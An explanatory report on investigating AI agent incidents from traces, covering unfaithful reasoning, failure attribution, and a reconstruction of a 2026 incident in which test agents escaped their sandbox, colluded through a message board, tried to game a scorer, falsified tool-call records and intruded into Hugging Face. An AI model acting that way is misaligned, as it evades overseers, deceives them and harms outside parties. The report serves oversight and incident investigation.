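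Experiments show that models often leave the real reason for an answer out of their written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models tended to shift towards (A) and justify it without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length on questions that contained hints. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, and answering test questions differs from running tools, so an investigator shouldn't apply these percentages to an agent's trace. The experiments do show that a reason's absence from the recorded text is poor evidence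 that it played no part.

What a company can read may also be a step removed from what the model generated, as with the reasoning summaries that Codex stores.

Recorded reasoning is still useful, like a witness statement, as a claim to check against other evidence. Statements about actions are easy to check. If the refund agent's reasoning included "I checked the status of the first refund" but an otherwise complete trace had no status call, the trace would contradict the statement. Statements about motives are harder to check, and testing them means replaying the run with the supposed reason removed. Reasoning that openly plans to get around a rule deserves more weight than reasoning that gives an innocent explanation, because a model that leaves out its real reasons can produce the innocent explanation just as easily.

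## Finding the step that went wrong in a long trace

Even with a complete, unaltered trace, an investigator has to work out which step caused the harm. One person can read the refund run's eight spans in a few minutes, but a coding agent's run can have hundreds, and the step that caused the harm may come long before anything looks wrong.

### Working back from the harm

The investigator should first state the harm exactly, using evidence from outside the trace if necessary. In the refund run, the harm was the second payment of €480, which completed at 12.8 seconds. "The agent repeated a refund" would be a worse starting point because it already names a cause.

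*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step where a failure becomes visible from the decisive step that led to it. The refund run ended normally, so its failure became visible only later, in the customer's bank account. The investigator therefore has to work backward from the harm, asking at each step whether a different choice would have prevented it.

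| Step | A different choice | Would it have prevented the double payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message, 12.9–14.2 s | Mention that the first refund call had timed out | No, but the company might have found the mistake sooner |
| Second refund call, 12.1–12.9 s | The tool rejects a repeat for the same booking | Yes |
| Model's request for that call, 10.1–12.1 s | Check the first refund's status, or pass the case to an employee | Yes |
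| First refund call, 5.1–10.1 s | The agent's program waits longer | Yes, because the payment took 5.6 seconds and the program gave up after 5.0 |
| Booking lookup, 2.1–2.5 s | None needed | No, because the booking and amount were correct |

Any one of three changes would have been enough, and researchers disagree about which step to blame in such cases. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it and letting the later steps follow from the correction turns the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses the same rule.

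Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, meaning the last step where another choice could still have helped. If a later component was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component.

Under the earliest-mistake rule, the step that went wrong is the first refund call, with its five-second limit, if the investigator counts that limit as a mistake. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the answer depends on which part of the system was responsible for preventing repeat refunds. If the company had made the refund tool responsible for rejecting them, the tool failed. Otherwise, the last missed chance to prevent the repeat was when the model requested a second refund without checking first. The trace doesn't record which part was responsible, so the investigator also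 needs the tool's specification.

Chen and colleagues' rule is usually more useful for an investigation, because choosing the earliest step can blame a decision that was reasonable at the time and that a later step could easily have corrected.

### The trigger and the conditions

A single step is still a poor explanation of the double refund. The model's request triggered it, but the request did harm only because the company had set a time limit shorter than some payments take and provided a refund tool that accepts repeats. If the agent had no tool for checking status, that would be another condition. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that when several causes interact, researchers can extend the search from one agent and one step to a chain of causes.

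The distinction matters most when the company decides what to fix. An instruction not to repeat refunds would make the trigger rarer, but a model may not follow it every time. A shared idempotency key would stop the second payment whether the model or a client library repeated the call. A longer time limit would help with payments that take six seconds, but not with ones that take a minute.

The conditions also affect who should be held responsible for the payment. Somebody chose the five-second limit, and somebody connected a tool that could pay the same refund twice. A report that covered only the model's request would leave out those decisions.

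### Testing the explanation by replay

This reasoning about what would have happened has not been tested yet. To test it, the company can repeatedly restart the run at 10.1 seconds, using a test copy of the payment service and the exact prompt the model received at that point, and count how often the model requests a second refund straight away.

The company then changes one thing at a time. Suppose the model repeats the refund in 17 of 20 replays of the original prompt, but in only 2 of 20 when the timeout message adds that the payment may still go through. The wording of the message is then probably part of the cause. If the model never repeated the refund in 20 replays of the original prompt, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), so the original run might have been unlucky.

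The conditions are easier to test than the trigger. Ordinary code determines whether the refund tool rejects a repeat request, so one or two tests can settle that.

Replays differ from each other because a language model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones. An operator can often set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely token each time, but small differences in how the provider's machines calculate can still change the output. The provider may also have withdrawn the model since the incident.

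Recorded tool results can replace the real tools in a replay only while the model makes the same calls as before. If it makes a new call, such as one to check the status of the first refund, there is no recorded result to return, and the company needs a working copy of the service. The replay also needs the model's dated version and settings, as well as the full prompt and tool definitions, which default traces omit.

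Chen and colleagues measured how much replay helps an automated investigator. They gave it 220 failed runs from three agent systems and let it re-run each system from a suspected step. The investigator found the decisive step in 33.3% of cases with replay, compared with 30.3% when it had only the traces. Most of the re-runs covered a single step, so longer ones might help more.

### How well people find the step

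This work is slow, and people don't always agree. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems for their dataset, Who&When. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, which took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their labels, and the three settled those cases by discussion.

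Chen and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. Even when an investigator is confident about a step, a competent colleague is therefore likely to name a different one fairly often.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) report what they call high agreement, but on a weaker measure. Their dataset has 148 OpenTelemetry traces in which annotators marked 841 errors. The agents were answering research questions from the GAIA test or fixing bugs from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Reviewers checked 63 of the traces and changed the labels on only 5–6% of spans. Reviewers may be inclined to leave existing labels alone, so this result probably overstates how often two people would agree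 if they labelled the traces independently.

The average software trace in *TRAIL* has about 617,000 tokens of raw data, which would take a person roughly 31 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An annotator spent about 40 minutes on each trace, and checking brought the total to two hours, so the annotators can't have read everything. Much of the raw data is probably repetition, but a reader still has to decide which parts to skip.

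The labels in these datasets are also opinions about what would have happened. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive mistake by what would happen if it were corrected, but their experts chose it by reading and discussion, without re-running the systems, so a model that disagrees with a label may occasionally be right.

MAST, another 2025 project, classifies failures but doesn't look for the decisive step. It lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, drawn from 200 traces. Deshpande and colleagues criticise it for covering only reasoning and coordination. Their own list includes execution failures, such as rate limits and timeouts, which someone investigating the refund run would need.

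### How well models find the step

The results from 2025 were poor. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Who&When in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, and repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, with 14.2% accuracy, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing, averaged the same way. All three methods fell to nearly zero accuracy on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

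These two scores can differ because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a reader can blame the right agent for the wrong step. That may be enough for an engineer deciding which agent to improve, but someone who has to explain a payment needs to know the correct step.

Incomplete logs were part of the problem. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the full prompt it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that nobody could reliably find the cause of at least 21% of its failures from such logs. In their own tests, an automated reader found the right step in 30% of cases when given full traces and in 17% when given only the agents' outputs. A default OpenTelemetry trace contains even less information than the Who&When logs.

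Accuracy on full traces was also higher when the model was given the right answer (30.3%) than when it wasn't (26.1%), which is a reason to establish the harm before asking a model to explain it. Later mistakes were easier to find in Magentic-One, a system where one agent directs several specialists. The model found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Early planning mistakes often became apparent only when something failed later.

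Newer models haven't solved this by themselves. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, repeated the *TRAIL* test with models from early 2026. The table gives the share of each model's reported errors that had both the right span and the right error type.

| Reader | Research traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
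| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace at once | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace at once | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span with checks on the whole run | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The newer models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though Madvil and colleagues left out traces that were too long for those models, including 23–29% of the software traces. A difference in set-up may explain part of the gap, because the 2025 figures come from a separate study by Deshpande and colleagues. Stronger models have come out since.

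The last row shows a large gain from how the trace is read. Madvil and colleagues' system assesses each span separately, then looks for patterns across the run. In one trace, an agent had to get two numbers from a YouTube video and made them up. The span checks caught a badly formed tool call that the whole-run checks missed, while only the whole-run checks caught the agent's poor searches and repeated failed calls.

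This result needs some caution because Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and because their measure counts only the errors that a reader reports. A reader that reported one correct error and missed five would score 100%. On a measure that penalises missed error types, GPT-5.4 improved much less, from 0.43 to 0.55 on research traces and from 0.50 to 0.70 on software traces. *TRAIL* tests whether a reader can find errors regardless of their importance, so an investigator with six errors from one trace, about the average, still has to decide which of them caused the harm.

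Other researchers are trying to find the faulty step without relying on a language model's general reading ability. Zhu (2026) reports that *StepFinder* has better step accuracy on Who&When than methods that use language models, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. It scores the steps without generating text, so it shows the investigator which step is the likely error but doesn't explain why. *DCFA* (2026) builds a graph of which steps depended on which, because existing methods perform worse on long traces.

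### Why evaluators read the logs

Companies and researchers also read traces to check whether test scores are misleading. Most tests of agents report only whether the agent passed each task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores can't justify trust in an agent. Readers have to assume that the score reflects real ability, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will work safely. The paper collects cases in which logs showed one of these assumptions to be wrong.

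Some scores were too high because web agents copied a test's answers from a public dataset, and coding agents on SWE-bench looked up the future state of the code they were supposed to fix. Other scores were too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated models' hacking ability because some models had refused the tasks. Other logs recorded harm that a pass or fail score would hide, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

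Kirgis and colleagues' main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer under a written policy. They concluded that 25 of its 50 tasks were faulty:

- nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy;
- eight had ambiguous instructions;
- eight had database or grading errors.

The researchers scored 13 models by the chance that all five attempts at a task would succeed. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. Their automated check covered only failed runs, so it couldn't catch tasks that had wrongly passed an agent. Some of the rise may come from this one-sided search.

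Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the simulated customer talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. That difference would matter to a company choosing between them for a refund desk.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people should just write better tests. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, especially in long tasks. Another objection is that only results matter, so a success by an unexpected route still counts. They reply that tests are meant to predict later behaviour, and a success that depends on a shortcut may disappear after a small change to the agent or its surroundings.

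The remaining objection is that reading logs at scale requires a language model, which adds its own errors and costs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than extra test runs. This objection is still the hardest to dismiss, partly because of their own results.

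### Checking a model that reads traces

Kirgis and colleagues asked two models to find the faulty τ-Bench tasks and compared the answers with their own manual check and a separate check by a team at Amazon.

| Reader | Tasks reported as faulty | Correct reports | Faulty tasks missed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 5 |

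The models missed less than the second human team did but raised more false alarms. About a third of GPT-5's reports were wrong, if the manual check was right. Such a model is therefore useful for narrowing down what a person reads, but not for deciding what went wrong.

How much false alarms matter depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for runs in which a coding agent deleted a database. Such runs are rare and easy for a person to confirm, so the search should accept false alarms to avoid missing a real case. Estimating how much a behaviour lowers the success rate requires low rates of both false alarms and misses. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also puts the purpose of the analysis first.

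The travel company could ask a model a narrow question, such as whether the agent repeated a refund without checking the first one. The company should write down what counts as a yes, give the model the agent's full instructions, and have people check a sample of the answers on runs that weren't used to write the question. The model should cite span IDs so that a person can look at the evidence.

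Models may also be better at finding roughly where an error occurred than at naming the exact step. On the longer-running systems in Who&When, after reading the log once, GPT-4o picked a step within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. Across many failures, it also correctly identified which agent was most often at fault.

A prompt injection captured in a trace can also mislead the model that reads the trace. The company should therefore give that model no tools that can change anything, and have a person read the captured text of any run where an attack is possible.

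## Investigating an incident from several parties' records

The travel company could explain its double refund with one trace and one payment log. But when an agent acts on several organisations' systems, each organisation holds only part of the record and may be unable to explain an incident alone. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in this position after the attack of July 2026.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. They used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, where they took over a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. From there they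 entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and Redwood Research each then reconstructed the incident. The METR and Redwood Research team worked inside OpenAI for six days. The reconstructions show what each step of a joint investigation contributes and where it can fail.

### Preserving the records

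Records can expire before anyone notices harm, but the response to an incident can destroy them even sooner, because the quickest way to remove an intruder is often to wipe and rebuild the affected machines.

On 5 July, six days before the agents entered Hugging Face, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders took the service offline and preserved its storage. A rebuilt version went online the next day. METR reports that this version started empty, without the messages agents had left on the old one. METR and Redwood later saw one transcript and no messages from before the rebuild. The old messages may survive in the storage OpenAI preserved, but the outside investigators had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

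Preservation worked better on 20 July. The agents had been storing files in a user's account on an outside hosting service ("Organization 1" in OpenAI's report). OpenAI preserved these files before removing them from public view. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them, which connected the two companies' investigations. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox while shutting the agents out, and its reconstruction depends on those logs.

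Agents can alter records too. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the board, because it found no successful deletion in the transcripts, but it can't rule it out. An earlier copy would have left the agents less time to make changes.

An investigator should therefore ask every party to preserve its records on the day the incident comes to light, before asking for access to them. The travel company would ask the model's provider, the payment service, the operators of any outside tools, and any service where the agent could store files. Each request needs a time range and any identifiers the other party might have logged, such as account names, network addresses and trace IDs.

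### Freezing the agent's configuration

The investigator has to preserve the model version, prompt and tools, as for any replay, and also the limits on how long the agent could run and which safeguards were on. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, is publicly available, but these agents ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Some also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

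After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary and doesn't name the model it tested, but the result suggests that an investigator who reran the incident with the public version would probably see the behaviour much less often and might wrongly conclude it was a fluke.

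Freezing a model can also prevent investigators from querying it. METR estimates that an internal research model, never intended for release, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July, encrypted it and restricted access. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but when METR and Redwood arrived on 29 July, they could query only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so. They therefore couldn't replay the incident with the model that had done most of it. An isolated machine for running the frozen model would have solved the problem, though OpenAI would have had to build one quickly and trust it.

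### Building one timeline

To join several logs, an investigator converts all times to one time zone, notes which log each entry came from, and looks for identifiers that appear in more than one log, like the request keys for the refunds. The investigator should match entries by time alone only as a last resort.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials that OpenAI's responders had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Two different intruders could have stolen the same credentials. But Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same account at Organization 1, and three matches of different kinds are hard to explain by coincidence.

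Hugging Face joined its records in a similar way. Its report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. According to the report's summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the actions came from the agents' logs on the Modal sandbox. Hugging Face then matched them with logs from its own platform. Its own logs alone would have shown what happened to its servers, but not the commands the agents ran elsewhere to prepare for the intrusion.

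The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available. METR estimated them itself and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The table compares some of these estimates with OpenAI's event log (all times UTC).

| Event | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
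|---|---|---|
| First message on the main board | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 |
| Agent shares working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 (14 credentials) | 10 July, about 09:40 (two credentials) |
| Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 |
| Agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 |

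The last three times agree closely. This supports METR's method but is weak evidence that the times are right, because both columns are based on OpenAI's data.

The seven-hour gap in the top row probably arose because OpenAI labelled its entry wrongly. The entry records that an agent created a directory in Artifactory, and the agents later used directory names as messages. According to the transcript METR read, the agent that founded the board made test directories for about seven hours before it posted a request for help. If both reports describe the same agent, the service's log was accurate and the error was in OpenAI's label.

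Another conflict remains unresolved. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face's timeline puts the first recovered command with full control of the outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's report puts the first code running there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. One clock may be wrong, or OpenAI may have missed an earlier agent. Logs from Modal or its customer might settle the question. Until then, a joint timeline should include the times from both sources and label them, because choosing one source would hide a possible gap in the records.

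### What each party could see

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Agents' logs from the Modal sandbox, matched with its own platform logs | Transcripts, service and security logs, and the actions of its own staff | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, a copy of the message board, and talks with nine researchers |
| Period | 9–13 July | 20 April to late July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
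| Best placed to establish | Which of its systems and data the agents reached | Earlier warnings, training history and its own response | How the agents worked together, as judged by outsiders |
| Missing | The agents' reasoning and their other activity inside OpenAI | Hugging Face's internal logs | OpenAI's response, and events before and after the period |

METR and Redwood had only the kinds of records that OpenAI also had, but they contributed a reading by people outside the company. The reports by Hugging Face and OpenAI aren't fully independent of each other either, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report (Fortune, 2026).

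The three accounts differ most on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the attack the same way. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of founding the board, the agents had found a way to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But their reasoning and messages indicated that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI's set-up had no such check.

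The actions alone don't show which explanation is right, since an agent might download test data for either purpose. METR's explanation seems better supported, because the agents had little need for solutions to tasks they had already judged impossible. The agents wrote the board messages to divide up work among themselves, so the messages are also better evidence of their aims than an account written for a supervisor. However, METR relied mostly on a language model to find and summarise the evidence.

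The records also give different impressions of how the attack ended. From Hugging Face's side, the attack stopped when the company cut off access on 13 July. But METR found that a large share of the agents, including all 11 it identified as the attack's main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July. Hugging Face's daily counts fit METR's finding. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for 11 July, 3,892 for 12 July and 1,130 for 13 July. METR suspects that some outside process killed the agents but doesn't know what it was, and OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for it. Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack on 12 July if the agents had kept running.

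### How the public account changed

| Date | Published by | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent system had broken in, and the model behind it was unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's, under test |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A timeline of about 17,600 actions, with the theft of test solutions as the likely aim |
| 5 August | OpenAI, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used message boards during training since May |
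| 26 August | METR and Redwood | About 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn about the scorer |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A dated record from April to July, including earlier alerts and the response to them |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) was accurate about what the company could observe. It described thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and said Hugging Face didn't know whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Neither was right, because the model belonged to a developer that had switched off some safeguards for a test.

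Later records also corrected details. For example, Dubach notes that Hugging Face changed its wording on the attack's length. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. An investigator can use the longer figure to decide which logs to collect, but the shorter one is a better guide to how long Hugging Face's data was exposed.

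### The warnings before July

OpenAI's report also lists earlier events that could have led the company to stop the tests. OpenAI discovered some of them only when it searched its records after the attack, so the table separates what was in the logs from what staff knew at the time, according to the report.

| Date | What the records show | What staff knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails | Nothing reported |
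| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and others find such notes and add their own | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent use the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator control of Artifactory | Nothing reported until July |
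| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes Artifactory unavailable | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and rebuilt the service |

The alert of 27 June matters most because it shows that responders had connected the test, the message board and the misuse of the network two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons.

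In July, OpenAI paused some tests, removed the shared credential that agents had used and blocked the weak points it knew of. But according to the report, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had described it a week earlier. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

The logging had worked, at least in part, since the tool raised an alert and people read it correctly. The failure was in getting from one team's finding to a decision by someone with the authority to stop the tests. A trace of the agents wouldn't record that failure, so an investigator would also need the alert's ticket, the on-call staff's notes, and a record of who approved the restart and what they knew.

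OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were, because a large research environment produces many alerts that lead nowhere. That is a weak defense of the 27 June decision, since responders had already worked out what the agents were doing. OpenAI is also the only source for this part of the account, because the agreed scope of METR's study excluded how the company detected and handled the incident.

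### Reading logs with a model

The records were too long for anyone to read in full unaided, so both outside parties used language models to help read them. METR describes most of its transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens each. The copy of the message board had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own servers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would have expected. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. METR ran into the same problem with GPT-5.6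 Sol's filters, which OpenAI switched off for the study.

The logs can be misleading. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training company SANS, describes Hugging Face's 17,000 logged events as full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software. An analyst could easily mistake something an agent only wrote about for something it did.

METR analysed the attack with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in it. METR considered whether the model might cover for the agents. It didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. It did catch ordinary mistakes. One analysis left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

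The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, the reviewing model suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. METR warns that its report may therefore make the agents' reasoning look better than it was. It also says it couldn't have done the study in the time available without a model.

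### How independent the study was

OpenAI had a lot of control over the study by METR and Redwood. It set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

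OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to them, except where noted in the report.

The selection of transcripts may have mattered more than the redactions. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These can't show how many agents saw the board and stayed out of the attack. METR pointed out this gap, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The additional records corrected at least one basic mistake. METR had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages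 was a project stage, and learned only on its last visit that it was the name of one of the main organising agents.

OpenAI deserves credit for providing the larger set of records, which exposed more of its agents' behaviour. But it shared them voluntarily, and another company might refuse.

METR's account of what it had and what it lacked shows the access that an investigator should ask for at the start:

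- every transcript that meets a neutral test, such as use of a shared service, with the raw reasoning included;
- exact times for individual actions;
- direct, read-only access to the logs of the systems involved, or at least an independent check that the extracts are complete;
- the ability to run the model and configuration from the incident;
- conversations with the staff who handled the incident;
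- enough computing capacity to analyse the records, and a model that won't refuse to read them.

This study left out three topics from an earlier METR post on what an independent investigation of an agent's behaviour could cover: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. On the last topic, OpenAI reported that the rate of cheating had risen during the relevant training runs and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. Neither report includes an outside check of OpenAI's findings against the training records.

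### Stating the basis and the limits of each finding

If a report states every finding with the same confidence, readers can't tell which findings have stronger evidence. The table groups some conclusions about the July attack by the records that support them.

| Finding | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers | Logs from the sandbox and from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's transcripts | Strong, because separate parties' records agree |
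| The agents were OpenAI's | Matching credentials, address and storage account, and OpenAI's transcripts | Strong |
| About 700 agents took part | Transcripts and messages, sorted largely by a model | Good for the scale, weaker for the exact number |
| They mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Recorded reasoning and messages | Moderate, and the other two accounts differ |
| The five datasets Hugging Face identified were the only customer content accessed | Hugging Face's logs | Depends on how complete those logs are |
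| On-call staff advised against stopping the test on 27 June | OpenAI's report | One party's word, though it counts against that party's interest |

Investigators should also list what they can't rule out from the records. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Some agents communicated through other services, some transcripts end early, and METR acknowledges that a skilful falsification might leave no evidence.

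The reports conflict on this point. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR, however, found falsified calls in its transcripts. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received, but neither report establishes this.

OpenAI found no evidence that other tests had run a piece of software that the agents had replaced with their own version. The strength of this finding depends on which logs would have recorded such a run and whether the agents could have changed those logs. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these credentials, but an investigator would still want to know whether anyone has checked the monitoring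 records after that date against a separate source.

### What an incident report should contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, proposes a framework for incident reports. Existing reporting systems rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. Ezell and co-authors group the possible causes of an incident into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a prompt injection) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

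The July attack had all three kinds of cause. The system factor was that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. The impossible tasks and the messages from other agents were contextual factors, and the mistaken expectation about the scorer was a cognitive one. A report based only on Hugging Face's records would have left out most of these causes.

The July reports suggest additions to the framework. An incident report should identify who selected the records and by what rule, which periods are missing, and where the parties' accounts conflict. It should list any earlier warnings, who saw them and what they decided. It should record when each affected party learned of the incident. Hugging Face didn't learn whose agents had attacked it until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

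### Could a system card have answered the same questions?

A system card published before July could have covered very little of this. System cards accompany releases, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. A card for GPT-5.6 Sol would describe the public model with its safeguards, but the agents under test ran without some of those safeguards. No card written beforehand could list the servers the agents would reach or record the decision of 27 June.

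A card could still have helped explain why the incident happened. OpenAI's report says that all current frontier language models sometimes cheat on tests, and that the main model had been trained to persist and to work with other agents. If a document, even an internal one, had described these traits before the test, the on-call staff would have had a reason to take a message board between agents more seriously.

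Documentation of the test would have been at least as useful. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Someone could have documented in advance that the test included impossible tasks and that a persistent agent might look for another way to pass.

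## Using traces to oversee agents while they run

Investigators read traces after harm has occurred, but supervisors can also use them to stop a run early. This works only if someone learns of a bad step in time and can act on it.

### From a span to a decision

In the refund run, the first refund call timed out at 10.1 seconds and the second began at 12.1. A simple rule could flag any refund call that follows a timed-out one. But OpenTelemetry's standard exporter sends spans in batches, only after they end, and by default waits up to five seconds between batches. The span for the timeout might not have left the agent's program until about 15 seconds into the run, in which case even an instant alert would have come after the second payment completed at 12.8 seconds.

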